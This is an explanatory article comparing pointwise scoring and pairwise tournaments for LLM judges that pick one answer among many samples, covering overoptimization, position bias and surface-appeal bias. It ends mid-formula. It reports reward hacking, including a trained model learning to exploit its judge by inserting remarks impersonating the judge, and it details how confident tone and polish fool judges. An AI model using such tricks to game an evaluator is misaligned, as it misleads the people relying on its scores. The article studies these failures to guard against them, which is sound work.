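# Judge Biases in Tournaments That Select Among Many Sampled Answers

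## How a judge picks one answer from many

A large language model writes an answer by drawing each piece at random from the likely continuations of the text so far. The same question therefore produces different answers on different tries, some right and some wrong. Best-of-n sampling uses this variation by drawing n answers to one question, picking one, and showing the user only that one. Each sampled answer is called a candidate, and all the candidates for one question make up the pool.

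Sampling many answers is attractive because it raises the chance that at least one is correct. If each try independently succeeds with probability s, a pool of n candidates contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. A model that is right one time in ten has a 57% chance of being right at least once in eight tries, and a better than 99% chance in fifty. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a DeepSeek coding model resolved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problem reports from software projects, with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt worked for 56% of them.

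Software tests could show which of those 250 attempts had worked, but most questions have no such test, so the answer has to be selected another way. The simplest rule is to return the most common answer. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) measured how often this rule misses a correct answer among the samples, using 256 answers from a very small model (one billion parameters) to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. At least one sampled answer was correct for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for 45%, and that figure barely improved after the first 64 samples. On easier school problems, with a larger model, the two figures were 100% and 87%.

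More sampling does not close this gap, because the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, describe a model that gives the right answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time. With enough samples, the right answer loses the vote almost every time. Essays and computer programs usually can't be chosen by vote, because no two candidates are alike. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term "selection bottleneck" for cases where perfect selection would improve results a great deal but the actual selection method achieves little of that improvement.

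### Scores and comparisons

The usual alternative to voting is to have a language model, called a judge, read the candidates. There are two ways to use a judge. In the first, the judge looks at each candidate alone and gives it a number, say from 1 to 10, called a pointwise score. The system then returns the candidate with the highest score. A reward model is a judge trained specifically to produce these scores, using records of which answers people preferred.

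The judge can also make a pairwise comparison, reading two candidates side by side and saying which is better, with or without the option of a tie. Each comparison covers only two candidates, so a system that relies on comparisons needs a tournament to combine the verdicts and pick a winner.

### A knockout with eight candidates

In a knockout tournament, candidates meet in pairs, losers drop out, and the system returns the last one left. *PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a school problem about finding the perimeter of a regular hexagon made of six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches. Each side is 7 inches long, so the answer is 42 inches. The tempting mistake is to multiply 21 by six and answer 126.

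Suppose a model samples eight candidates, A to H. A, E and H answer 42. B, C and F answer 126, D answers 84 and G answers 21. The tournament might then go like this:

1. A meets B. The judge notices that B has counted edges inside the hexagon, and A advances.
2. C meets D. Both are wrong, so a wrong candidate advances whatever the judge does. Say it is C.
3. E meets F. E is right, but F sets out its working in neat numbered steps and the judge picks F. E is out for good.
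4. G meets H, and H advances.
5. A meets C in the second round, and A advances.
6. F meets H. The numbered steps win again, and a second correct candidate is gone.
7. A meets F in the final. If A wins, the user gets 42. If the numbered steps work a third time, the user gets 126.

Picking one answer from eight takes seven matches because each match removes one candidate. A pool of n candidates always needs n − 1 matches. The number of rounds grows much more slowly because each round halves the field, so eight candidates need three rounds and 1,024 need ten. The drawback is that, with eight candidates, even the finalists meet only three of their seven rivals, and one bad verdict is enough to remove a good candidate.

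Chen and colleagues calculated how a knockout tournament changes the chance of selecting a correct answer. The winner of a match is correct if both entrants are correct, or if exactly one is and the judge identifies it. Suppose there are eight candidates, 30% of sampled answers are correct, and the judge picks the correct answer from a mixed pair 70% of the time. Then 0.3² + 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 38%, of first-round winners are correct. This rises to 48% in the second round and 58% for the overall winner. That is a respectable gain for a judge with this error rate, although the pool contains at least one correct candidate 94% of the time.

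Chen and colleagues prove that the chance of failure shrinks towards zero as the pool grows, provided the judge beats a coin flip on every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate, not just on average. They concede that this makes the assumption somewhat restricted. This judge doesn't meet it, because it does worse than a coin flip against candidate F.

### Round-robin and the Bradley–Terry formula

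In a round-robin, every candidate meets every other. Eight candidates need 28 comparisons and twenty need 190, so the cost grows with the square of the pool. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, describe the exchange for choosing among mathematical proofs: comparing all pairs is more accurate than a knockout and far more expensive. Many systems economise by giving each candidate only a handful of random opponents. A raw count of wins is then unfair, since some candidates draw weak opponents and others strong ones. The standard correction is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each candidate a strength, and if A has strength a and B has strength b, then

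P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two candidates of equal strength are evenly matched, a one-point lead gives the stronger candidate a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. A fitting procedure searches for the strengths that make the recorded results most likely, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. The system's answer is the candidate with the greatest strength. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) offers a knockout to find the best candidate and a round-robin to rank the whole pool using Elo ratings, which are closely related to Bradley–Terry.

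### What happens when the highest score wins

All this machinery needs a justification, because pointwise scores are simpler and cheaper. Part of the justification is a well-known failure of scores.

A judge's score measures apparent quality, which is a candidate's true quality (how good or correct it is by a standard the judge does not see) plus the effect of anything else about the candidate that influences the judge. Picking the highest score selects for both parts, so the winner tends to be good and also overrated by the judge. As the pool grows, the top score and the largest scoring errors both increase.

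Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they treated one large reward model's scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models to predict them. They then sampled n answers, picked the one that a small model scored highest, and scored it with the large model. As n grew, the large model's score first rose and then fell. The curve followed the formula d(α − βd), where α measures the gain from selection, β the damage, and d how far selection has moved the output from the model's ordinary answers. The distance d grows very slowly with n, from about 2.4 at n = 1,000 to about 3.2 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

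Random error alone would not produce that fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the scoring error is independent of true quality and both follow a bell curve, selection raises the two in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, a candidate that scores two points above average is on average one point better in true quality, so more selection still helps, though by less than the score rises. True quality falls only when there are other kinds of error, such as rare features that earn very high scores but have little to do with being right. This regime is called *overoptimization*, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines strictly as a higher score going with lower true quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where it begins the "hacking threshold" and proves that, under mild conditions, best-of-n has at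 most one such turning point.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) still found this effect in *From Curiosity to Caution*, where they ran best-of-n with a reward model on answers from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. On school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks on which this reward model did badly from the start, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. These are small models, and the size of the drop will vary. All of this evidence is also about scores, since none of these experiments used a tournament.

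### Why comparison looked like a way out

The first argument for tournaments is that judges have trouble scoring answers on a consistent scale. Selection by score works only if an 8 means the same thing for every candidate. Human judges have this trouble too. Liu and colleagues point to an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, where expert reviewers with the same rubric gave the same papers very different marks. Reward models have a further problem because their training usually teaches them only which of two answers should score higher, so the absolute numbers can drift. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, argue that judges with nothing to compare an answer against often give high marks to wrong answers that look plausible.

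Scores can also be too coarse to separate the candidates. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge that scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, so 67% of pairs of answers to the same question tied. In Landesberg's example, four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system picks at random and gets an average quality of 0.74 instead of 0.90. Comparing two candidates requires much less of the judge, which only has to pick the better one, whether both are excellent or both are poor.

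The second argument is that seeing two solutions side by side draws a judge's attention to where they differ, even though each may sound fine when read alone. Guan and Du (2026) make this argument in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, where their own system runs a knockout in which several judges each compare one aspect of the answers. They use the example of an optometrist, who asks patients whether lens one or lens two is clearer rather than what their prescription should be. In another of their examples, two solutions count the ways to arrange seven numbers around a circle under certain restrictions. The solutions agree on which numbers can be neighbours and on how many orders are possible for the rest, but one then multiplies by the seven positions where the number 7 could sit and gets 56, while the other omits that step and gets 8. A judge that reads only the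 second solution could easily miss the omission.

Both arguments are reasonable grounds to expect the judge to make fewer mistakes, but selection may still exploit the mistakes that remain. A judge that is right more often on average may still favor one kind of wrong answer, and a large pool is more likely to contain an answer of that kind.

### Two systems in use

PairJudge RM is a seven-billion-parameter judge that Liu and colleagues trained on 432,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions. It reads two solutions, writes out its reasoning, and marks each as right or wrong. In the tournament, solutions with the same final answer form a team and do not play each other. If the judge marks one solution right and the other wrong, the first advances. If it marks both right, one advances at random, and if it marks both wrong, both are eliminated. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the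 tournament averaged 73.0% accuracy across three models that wrote the solutions and pools of 16, 32 and 64 solutions. Majority voting averaged 69.4% and the best reward model 66.3%. On harder olympiad problems, the tournament led voting by only about a point, 33.9% to 32.8%.

*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model to write the candidates and judge them, which in the main experiments is Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system samples 20 programs for a competitive programming problem and compares each with four random others, shuffling which comes first because judges can favour a position. It then ranks the programs with the Bradley–Terry formula and discards the bottom quarter. The model rewrites the rest using criticisms it wrote during the comparisons, and the top quarter is also kept unchanged. After three such rounds, the system compares each candidate with ten others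 to pick the winner. The process takes about 285 calls to the model per problem.

On 192 problems, a single sample passed 61% of the time, and the first pool of 20 contained a passing program for 83% of the problems. The first ranking, before any rewriting, put a passing program on top for 72%, so comparison achieved about half the gain of a perfect choice. Rewriting and the final ranking raised this to 83%. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a similar "idea tournament" of pairwise comparisons inside Co-Scientist, its system for proposing scientific hypotheses.

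OpenDeepThink did worse outside programming. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that spans many academic fields, the top-ranked answer was right 58.5% of the time at first and 54.3% after two rounds of ranking and rewriting. The largest losses came in the humanities and social sciences and in a mixed "other" group, but those groups had only eight and ten questions, so the figures are unreliable. Zhou and colleagues say one limitation of the system is that its ranking inherits the judge's biases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in ranking candidates by average win rate, since one incorrect candidate with an unusually high win rate is enough to break their guarantee. They compare this to the way best-of-n fails with an imperfect scorer. A tournament replaces scores with comparisons but still relies on a judge, which leaves open the question of which judge errors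 can still be exploited.

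## Whether comparing two answers is harder to fool than scoring each

Several teams have tried pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring on the same pairs of answers. Which method comes out ahead depends on the pairs.

### How much of the possible gain a judge captures

Landesberg makes the most detailed case for comparing answers. The benchmark used has 5,000 questions that users asked chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena, with four candidate answers to each. Two are samples from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, one is from the same model with different instructions, and one is from a 405-billion-parameter Llama, so the candidates are a little more varied than a pool from one model. Each candidate has a reference score between 0 and 1, which stands in for its true quality.

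Over the whole benchmark, the judge's pointwise scores have a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. This partly reflects the judge's ability to tell questions that every model answers well from questions that every model answers poorly, which doesn't help it choose among four answers to the same question. About 81% of the variation in the reference scores is between questions. Among answers to the same question, the correlation drops to 0.27, and the judge picks the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

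Landesberg's main measure is *recovery*, the share of the possible gain from selection that the judge captures:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best candidate − random pick),

where each term is an average reference score. In Landesberg's four-candidate example, where a random pick averages 0.74 and the best candidate scores 0.90, a judge with 21% recovery would average about 0.78. On the benchmark, recovery was 21.0%.

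The judge's frequent ties seemed to be the main problem, so Landesberg took 7,000 pairs and asked the judge to compare the two answers directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. For a pair with qualities of 0.90 and 0.70, choosing at random would average 0.80, scoring each answer separately would average 0.82, and comparing them directly would average 0.86.

The judge could often tell which answer was better even when its coarse scores tied. In 3,662 pairs, it gave both answers the same score although their reference scores differed. When it compared the answers directly, it named a winner in 98% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66% for pairs close in quality to 94% for pairs far apart.

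Singh and colleagues found an advantage for comparison on programming and mathematics problems, where the correct answer is known without relying on a language model. Their judge rated both solutions in a pair from 1 to 10, the same scale it used for solutions seen alone, so a finer scale cannot explain the result. Selecting by comparison raised accuracy by up to 10% over selecting by pointwise score, and it stayed ahead when both methods used the same number of model calls. Their system also chooses which candidates to compare and gives lopsided wins more weight than narrow ones, so the gain comes from the whole tournament and not just from comparison.

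### Weaker results with four candidates

Landesberg's 61.2% is for choosing between two answers. It includes 500 easy pairs in which one answer came from a model told to be unhelpful, and these raise the figure.

Landesberg tried two ways of extending the test to all four candidates. The first reused the existing comparisons to rank the candidates on 3,741 questions by their wins, and recovery was 51.3%, against 20.7% for pointwise scores. But 7,000 comparisons spread over 3,741 questions come to fewer than two of the six possible matches each, and Landesberg treats the result as exploratory. The second was a proper round-robin with all six matches, and here comparison lost:

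| Judge | Questions | Recovery, pointwise scores | Recovery, full round-robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The round-robin also used more than twice as much text. The samples are small, but they are the closest thing in the audit to a real tournament, and the results for both judges count against the idea that comparing two answers is harder to fool than scoring each.

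The reference scores are another weakness. Landesberg takes them as given, but *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same benchmark, in which GPT-5 produced the reference scores and no human rated the answers. Landesberg's judge was the same version of GPT-5, so a high recovery may partly mean that GPT-5 agrees with itself, including where it is wrong.

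The figures for GPT-5 are also hard to reconcile. When it scores candidates one at a time, it recovers 21.0% of the gain on the main benchmark but 79.8% on the small round-robin test. One possible explanation is that Landesberg and Narayan's judge scores came from GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model. If the 21% came from that model, some of the increase to 61.2% would be due to a better judge. Landesberg reports using the same judge for both methods, so this is only a suspicion, but it is a good reason not to rely on the exact size of the increase.

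### Removing ties without a comparison

If ties are the problem, a system can also reduce them by improving the scores. Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times and averaged the results. The share of questions with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Newer judges may also produce fewer ties. In a separate test on 500 questions, GPT-5.2 gave equal scores to only a quarter of pairs and recovered 69.4% of the gain without comparing answers. That result may have benefited from reference scores produced by a closely related model.

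*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets finer scores from a single reading by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before writing one, and a standard judge reports only the most probable. Suppose the judge gives a 20% probability to a score of 7, 50% to 8 and 30% to 9. The usual score is 8, but the weighted average is 8.1, which would beat a rival answer whose average is 7.9.

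Kwok and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Ordinary scores tied in 27% of comparisons. Using the probabilities of all 20 score levels, instead of only the most likely one, raised the share of pairs that the judge ordered correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Their judge reads both attempts before scoring either, so this is not a clean test of scoring each attempt on its own. But it shows that some ties occur because keeping only the most likely score discards information in the judge's probabilities.

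### When the worse answer looks better

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that comparing answers can make a judge easier to fool. They used two tests, MT-Bench and LLMBar-Adversarial. MT-Bench has 80 questions with answers from various chatbots, and they used 1,131 human verdicts on which of two answers was better. LLMBar-Adversarial has 319 pairs built to mislead, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks more impressive but departs from it. If the instruction asked for a one-sentence summary, the misleading answer might be an elegant three-paragraph analysis.

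The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the human verdict.

| Judge | MT-Bench, pointwise | MT-Bench, pairwise | LLMBar, pointwise | LLMBar, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

Every judge was more accurate comparing answers than scoring them on MT-Bench, but less accurate on LLMBar. Asking GPT-4o-mini to explain its reasoning before comparing lowered its accuracy on LLMBar to 63.0%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse than chance, a case that proofs about knockout tournaments have to rule out.

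The reversal may be partly due to how Jeong and colleagues computed the pointwise scores. On LLMBar, they averaged the scores over the judge's probabilities, much as Kwok and colleagues do, but on MT-Bench they used the plain scores. Pointwise scoring thus had the finer scale only on LLMBar, where it won, and ties between the coarser scores may explain part of its poor showing on MT-Bench. Even so, comparison was worse than fine-grained pointwise scoring at resisting the misleading answers in LLMBar.

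Jeong and colleagues then read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer but picked that answer anyway. A judge can therefore notice the difference that matters and still give it too little weight, which complicates Guan and Du's argument that seeing two solutions together draws a judge's attention to where they differ. Jeong and colleagues compare this to an interviewer who hires the more fluent of two engineers over the one with stronger technical skills. Their proposed remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them.

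These judges are old now, and comparing answers instead of scoring each one already hurt the strongest judge only slightly. GPT-4o did two points worse on LLMBar when comparing, while GPT-4o-mini did ten points worse.

### Later tests of the same effect

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) also found that pairwise comparison was easier to fool than pointwise scoring. After a judge had chosen between two MT-Bench answers, a language model rewrote the losing answer in a more confident, more elaborate or more flattering tone, with instructions to leave the facts alone and preserve any errors. The rewritten answer then overtook its rival in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only about 9% of cases when the judge scored each answer separately. The judges were Llama and Qwen models with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the large ones were hardly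 more resistant than the small ones.

This experiment measures how easily a verdict changes, but a changed verdict may be an improvement if the original loser was the better answer. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran another test using prompts with requirements that a simple program can check, such as exactly three paragraphs or certain keywords. Both methods usually identified the compliant answer when the tone was plain. When the non-compliant answer had a confident tone, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, while pointwise accuracy hardly changed. The drop in pairwise accuracy was especially sharp when the answer broke only one or two of the three instructions.

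They also looked at pairs in which both answers followed every instruction, so the right verdict was a tie. Pointwise scores tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, depending on the judge, while pairwise verdicts were ties on 2% to 7%. The judges could declare a tie and were told to do so when the answers were equally good. Guan and Du's judge can also answer that it has no preference, but offering that option evidently does not guarantee that a judge will use it.

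*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports something similar for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Their average scores for the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten, respectively, which is too little to show that either answer was better. The judges still picked winners when they had to compare the answers, but on many of the closest questions the winner changed between attempts.

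A low tie rate therefore counts as a success in Landesberg's audit and a failure in these two studies, and both readings can be correct. In Landesberg's data, many of the tied answers did differ, and the judge usually found the better one. Tripathi and colleagues built pairs with no difference in compliance, so only tone was left to decide the verdict. Picking either of two equally good candidates does no harm in that match, but when one is slightly better, tone can lead the judge to pick the other.

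### Comparison as a reward in training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested comparison under heavier pressure than selection applies. They used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that it produces more of whatever earns a reward. In selection, the model stays the same and the judge can only choose among answers the model already writes.

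Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the judge read one solution and voted several times on whether its answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. In the pairwise version, the judge read two solutions to the same problem and picked one, which earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. The model learned to exploit the judge faster in the pairwise version than in the baseline, although the team had thought a wrong solution might be less persuasive beside a correct one. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the judge was choosing on grounds other than correctness.

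This preliminary run, which they describe in an appendix, had no separate validation problems, and they did not study in detail what the model had learned to write. They did give both versions the same number of judgments, by cutting the baseline from eight votes per solution to seven. They got better results from a different change, in which the same model also learned to criticise solutions and the judge read its critique before voting.

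There are two reasons to be careful about applying this result to tournaments. First, training can create tricks that ordinary sampling would rarely produce. In the baseline runs, for example, the model learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in nearly every solution. Second, pairwise training gives a reward for every pair, even when both solutions are wrong, whereas the baseline judge can reject both. A standard knockout has the same weakness, since one answer always advances.

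Experiments with images and video suggest the opposite. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes an image generator trained on a reward model's scores, which drifted towards dark pictures that scored well. The researchers then kept the same scores but rewarded each image for the share of other images it outscored. The drift shrank substantially, although no judge looked at two images together, so the experiment separates the effect of relative rewards from that of side-by-side judging. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) reports that a pairwise reward gave more realistic vehicles in generated driving videos, with fewer artefacts than a pointwise reward. Its explanation is that training on raw scores can turn negligible differences into strong and misleading signals.

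That benefit does not carry over to selection. If a system converts scores into wins, the candidate with the highest score also has the most wins and is still selected. Comparison can change which candidate a tournament selects only by breaking ties or by changing how the judge reads the answers.

### Why both sets of results can be right

A simple model shows how those two effects can pull in opposite directions. Let q be candidate A's lead over B in true quality, and let s be its lead in surface appeal, such as polish or a confident tone. A's lead in apparent quality is then

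D = q + b × s,

where b is the weight that the judge gives to surface appeal. The judge should pick A when D is positive, but a coarse pointwise scale turns a small D into a tie and a random choice. Comparison removes most of those ties. The LLMBar and tone experiments suggest that it also increases b.

A larger b does no harm when the better answer also looks better, and breaking ties then only helps. But when the worse answer looks better, b can decide the match. Suppose A leads by 2 in quality and trails by 3 in appeal. With b = 0.5, D is 0.5 and the judge correctly picks A. With b = 0.8, D is −0.4 and it picks B. The judge may have noticed A's lead in quality in both cases, which would fit the 64 explanations in which the judge named the real flaw and then chose the flawed answer. Nobody has measured b directly, but the model accounts for most of the conflict between the studies. It does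 not explain why comparison did worse than scoring in Landesberg's round-robin, where the candidates were ordinary answers not designed to mislead.

Jeong and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how common misleading pairs must be before comparing answers does worse than scoring each one. GPT-4o-mini gains 5.5 points from comparing on MT-Bench and loses 10.0 on LLMBar. In a mixture of the two kinds of pair, comparison would do worse once misleading pairs exceeded about 35% of the total. For GPT-4o, which gains 17.1 points and loses 1.9, the break-even point is about 90%. Both thresholds are probably too high, because the plain pointwise scores on MT-Bench made the gain from comparison look larger.

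By this estimate, comparison is the better default for a strong judge facing an ordinary pair of answers. But pairs become less ordinary in the later rounds of a tournament, because obviously wrong answers tend to lose early and the wrong answers that remain are increasingly ones that look right.

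## Which judge errors cancel over a tournament and which accumulate

A wrong verdict does little lasting damage if its cause doesn't recur in later matches. A weak answer that wins its first match by luck has no advantage in its second, but one that wins because it looks right keeps that advantage in every later round.

Two more terms in the formula for a single comparison show the difference. If the judge reads A first, A's lead over B is

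D = q + b × s + k + e,

where q is A's lead in true quality and b × s is the effect of its lead in surface appeal, as before. The new terms are k, the bonus for whichever answer comes first (negative if the judge favours the second), and e, which is random noise. The noise changes every time the judge answers, and the bonus passes to B when the two answers swap places. Surface appeal belongs to the candidates themselves, so A takes it into every match. A tournament therefore faces three kinds of error: random noise, order effects and candidate-attached bias.

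### Random noise

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured noise by putting each of 29 questions to two small OpenAI judges 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on roughly a third of the questions, but on eight of the 29, more than a fifth of the verdicts were in the minority. The paper used pairs of answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between trials, so these figures include some order effects and probably overstate the noise in an ordinary match.

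Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors. If each independent verdict is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. In the 29-question study, 11 verdicts were enough on average to reproduce the 50-verdict majority 95% of the time. But repetition only strengthens the judge's existing leaning, so if each verdict is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

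In actual tournaments, repeating the question has helped only a little. Chen and colleagues ran their judges at a setting that makes the output less random, and found almost no benefit from asking about a pair more than twice, once in each order. Guan and Du compared knockouts that asked "which solution is better?" once per match with knockouts that asked five times. Across four tests and two models writing the solutions, the extra questions raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, accuracy with GPT-5.2's solutions rose from 66.7% to 69.3%. A different way of judging reached 82.7% with pools of the same size, so the knockout judge was still rejecting many correct candidates even when asked five times, and most of those rejections can't have been noise.

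### Measuring order effects

A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still give verdicts that depend on the order of the answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured repeatability and the order effect separately by sending 15 judges the same prompt several times and then sending it with the answers swapped. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o gave the same verdict practically every time the prompt was repeated, but chose the same answer after a swap in only 76% of pairs. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the figures were 97% and 62%. Asking these judges again in the same order would not have cancelled the order effect.

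Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured 21 newer judges on MT-Bench. They showed every pair in both orders and calculated how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. The right-hand column below is calculated from their figures. If a judge always names a winner, the answer shown first wins one of the two showings when the verdict is consistent, and both or neither when the verdict depends on order. The share of pairs whose verdict depends on order is therefore at least twice the win rate's distance from 50%.

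| Judge | Distance of first answer's win rate from 50% | Pairs decided by order, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points | 25% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points | 38% |

These figures are minimums, because a judge that favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others can have an overall lean of zero. The two judges at the bottom of the table also scored above 0.95 out of 1 for repeatability, so anyone who checked only whether a judge agreed with itself would have approved both.

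The direction of the effect is hard to predict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lean of only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test. But on summaries of news articles, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs in which the same model's verdict depended on order. The model chose the second answer both times in 794 of them and the first answer both times in only one. Guan and Du's results show that the direction can change even when the judge and the problems stay the same. On problems from a Harvard–MIT mathematics tournament, GPT-5-mini picked the first solution in 35% of comparisons when GPT-5.2 had written the solutions, and in 68% when the much weaker Qwen3-8B had. The judge could also express no preference, which might explain part of the first figure's shortfall from 50%, but not the 68%. A fixed correction for this judge, such as a small handicap for the second answer, would have made one of the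 two cases worse.

The newest judges seem to be much less affected by the order of the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 439 pairs of answers. They took the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped and subtracted the share that changed when the same prompt was resent. If 10% change after a swap and 4% change anyway, for example, order accounts for 6 points. By this measure, order hardly affected the 2026 language models. It did affect all eight typed decision models in the study, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Those models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, which makes them tempting for a tournament with hundreds of matches.

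Lukassen and colleagues used pairs of one preferred and one rejected answer from a training dataset. Many tournament matches will be closer than that, since candidates that come from one model and have survived the same early rounds are likely to be similar in quality. Shi and colleagues found that order matters most when two answers are similar in quality. Part of this pattern comes from their method, because they estimated quality from the judges' own verdicts and counted a verdict that changed when the answers were swapped as a tie. But the formula also predicts this pattern, because k can change the sign of D only when the rest of D is small.

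### Removing order effects

Order effects are easy to neutralize because an answer's position can change from match to match. A system can randomize the order for each match, as OpenDeepThink does. Guan and Du instead ask for a verdict in each order and choose between the verdicts at random if they disagree.

If a judge always names a winner, asking it once in a random order gives each candidate the same chance of advancing as asking in both orders and tossing a coin when the verdicts disagree. Suppose the judge picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. With a random order, A's chance is the average, 70%. With both orders, A wins both verdicts 45% of the time and exactly one 50% of the time. The coin gives A half of those split cases, so its chance is again 70%. The second question doubles the number of judge calls and is useful only if the system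 does more with a disagreement than toss a coin. In a round-robin, a disagreement could count as half a win for each side, which makes the ranking less dependent on luck. If the judge reports probabilities, the system can average them over the two orders and advance the candidate with the higher average. In the example, A would average 70% and advance every time.

Both methods depend on keeping position unrelated to the candidates. If a system compares the best answer so far with one new challenger after another, and always shows the current best first, a judge that favours the first position will help whichever candidate takes the lead early, so the order effect behaves like a bias attached to that candidate.

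Randomizing the order turns position bias into a coin flip in matches the judge considers close. The coin flip can still eliminate a correct answer, since one of two answers that look equally good may be wrong. But neither this randomized bias nor pure noise can make the expected result worse than picking a candidate at random, because even if either decided every match, each candidate would have the same chance of winning.

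### Why more matches do not remove a candidate's own advantage

More comparisons don't reduce candidate-attached bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove this for the Bradley–Terry model in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* If the judge gives a bonus to some feature, such as elaborate wording, each candidate's fitted strength converges to its true quality plus its bonus as matches are added. The ranking is then wrong for every pair in which the worse candidate's bonus exceeds the better one's by more than the difference in their quality.

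Xu and colleagues show that a system can't estimate the judge's bonus from the results and subtract it, because the results don't contain the necessary information. Suppose an elaborate answer beats a plain one 73% of the time, whichever is shown first. The elaborate answer may be one point better, with elaboration itself having no effect on the verdict. Or the two may be equally good, with the judge adding one point for elaboration. Both explanations predict the same results in every match, because the answer is equally elaborate each time it is compared. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not help distinguish the explanations.

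The position bonus can be measured by having the judge compare the same two answers in both orders. Xu and colleagues estimated it this way for each judge, and found that some judges strongly favored the first answer and others the second. Measuring the effect of elaboration would instead require plain and elaborate versions of the same content, or trusted labels from outside the tournament.

### How a type of answer spreads through a bracket

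The effect on a knockout can be calculated exactly if the candidates are independent samples, the bracket is random, and the number of candidates is a power of two. Each candidate must also belong to a type, such as "correct", and the chance of winning a match must depend only on the two candidates' types.

Let p_i be the share of type i among the candidates entering a round, meaning the chance that any given entrant is of that type. Let w_ij be the chance that type i beats type j. The two entrants in a match come from separate parts of the bracket, so their types are independent. As in the earlier calculation that turned 30% correct candidates into 38% correct first-round winners, a winner of type i can arise in two ways. Either both entrants are of that type (probability p_i²), or one is and it beats an entrant of another type j (probability 2 p_i p_j w_ij for each j). The share of type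 i among the winners is therefore

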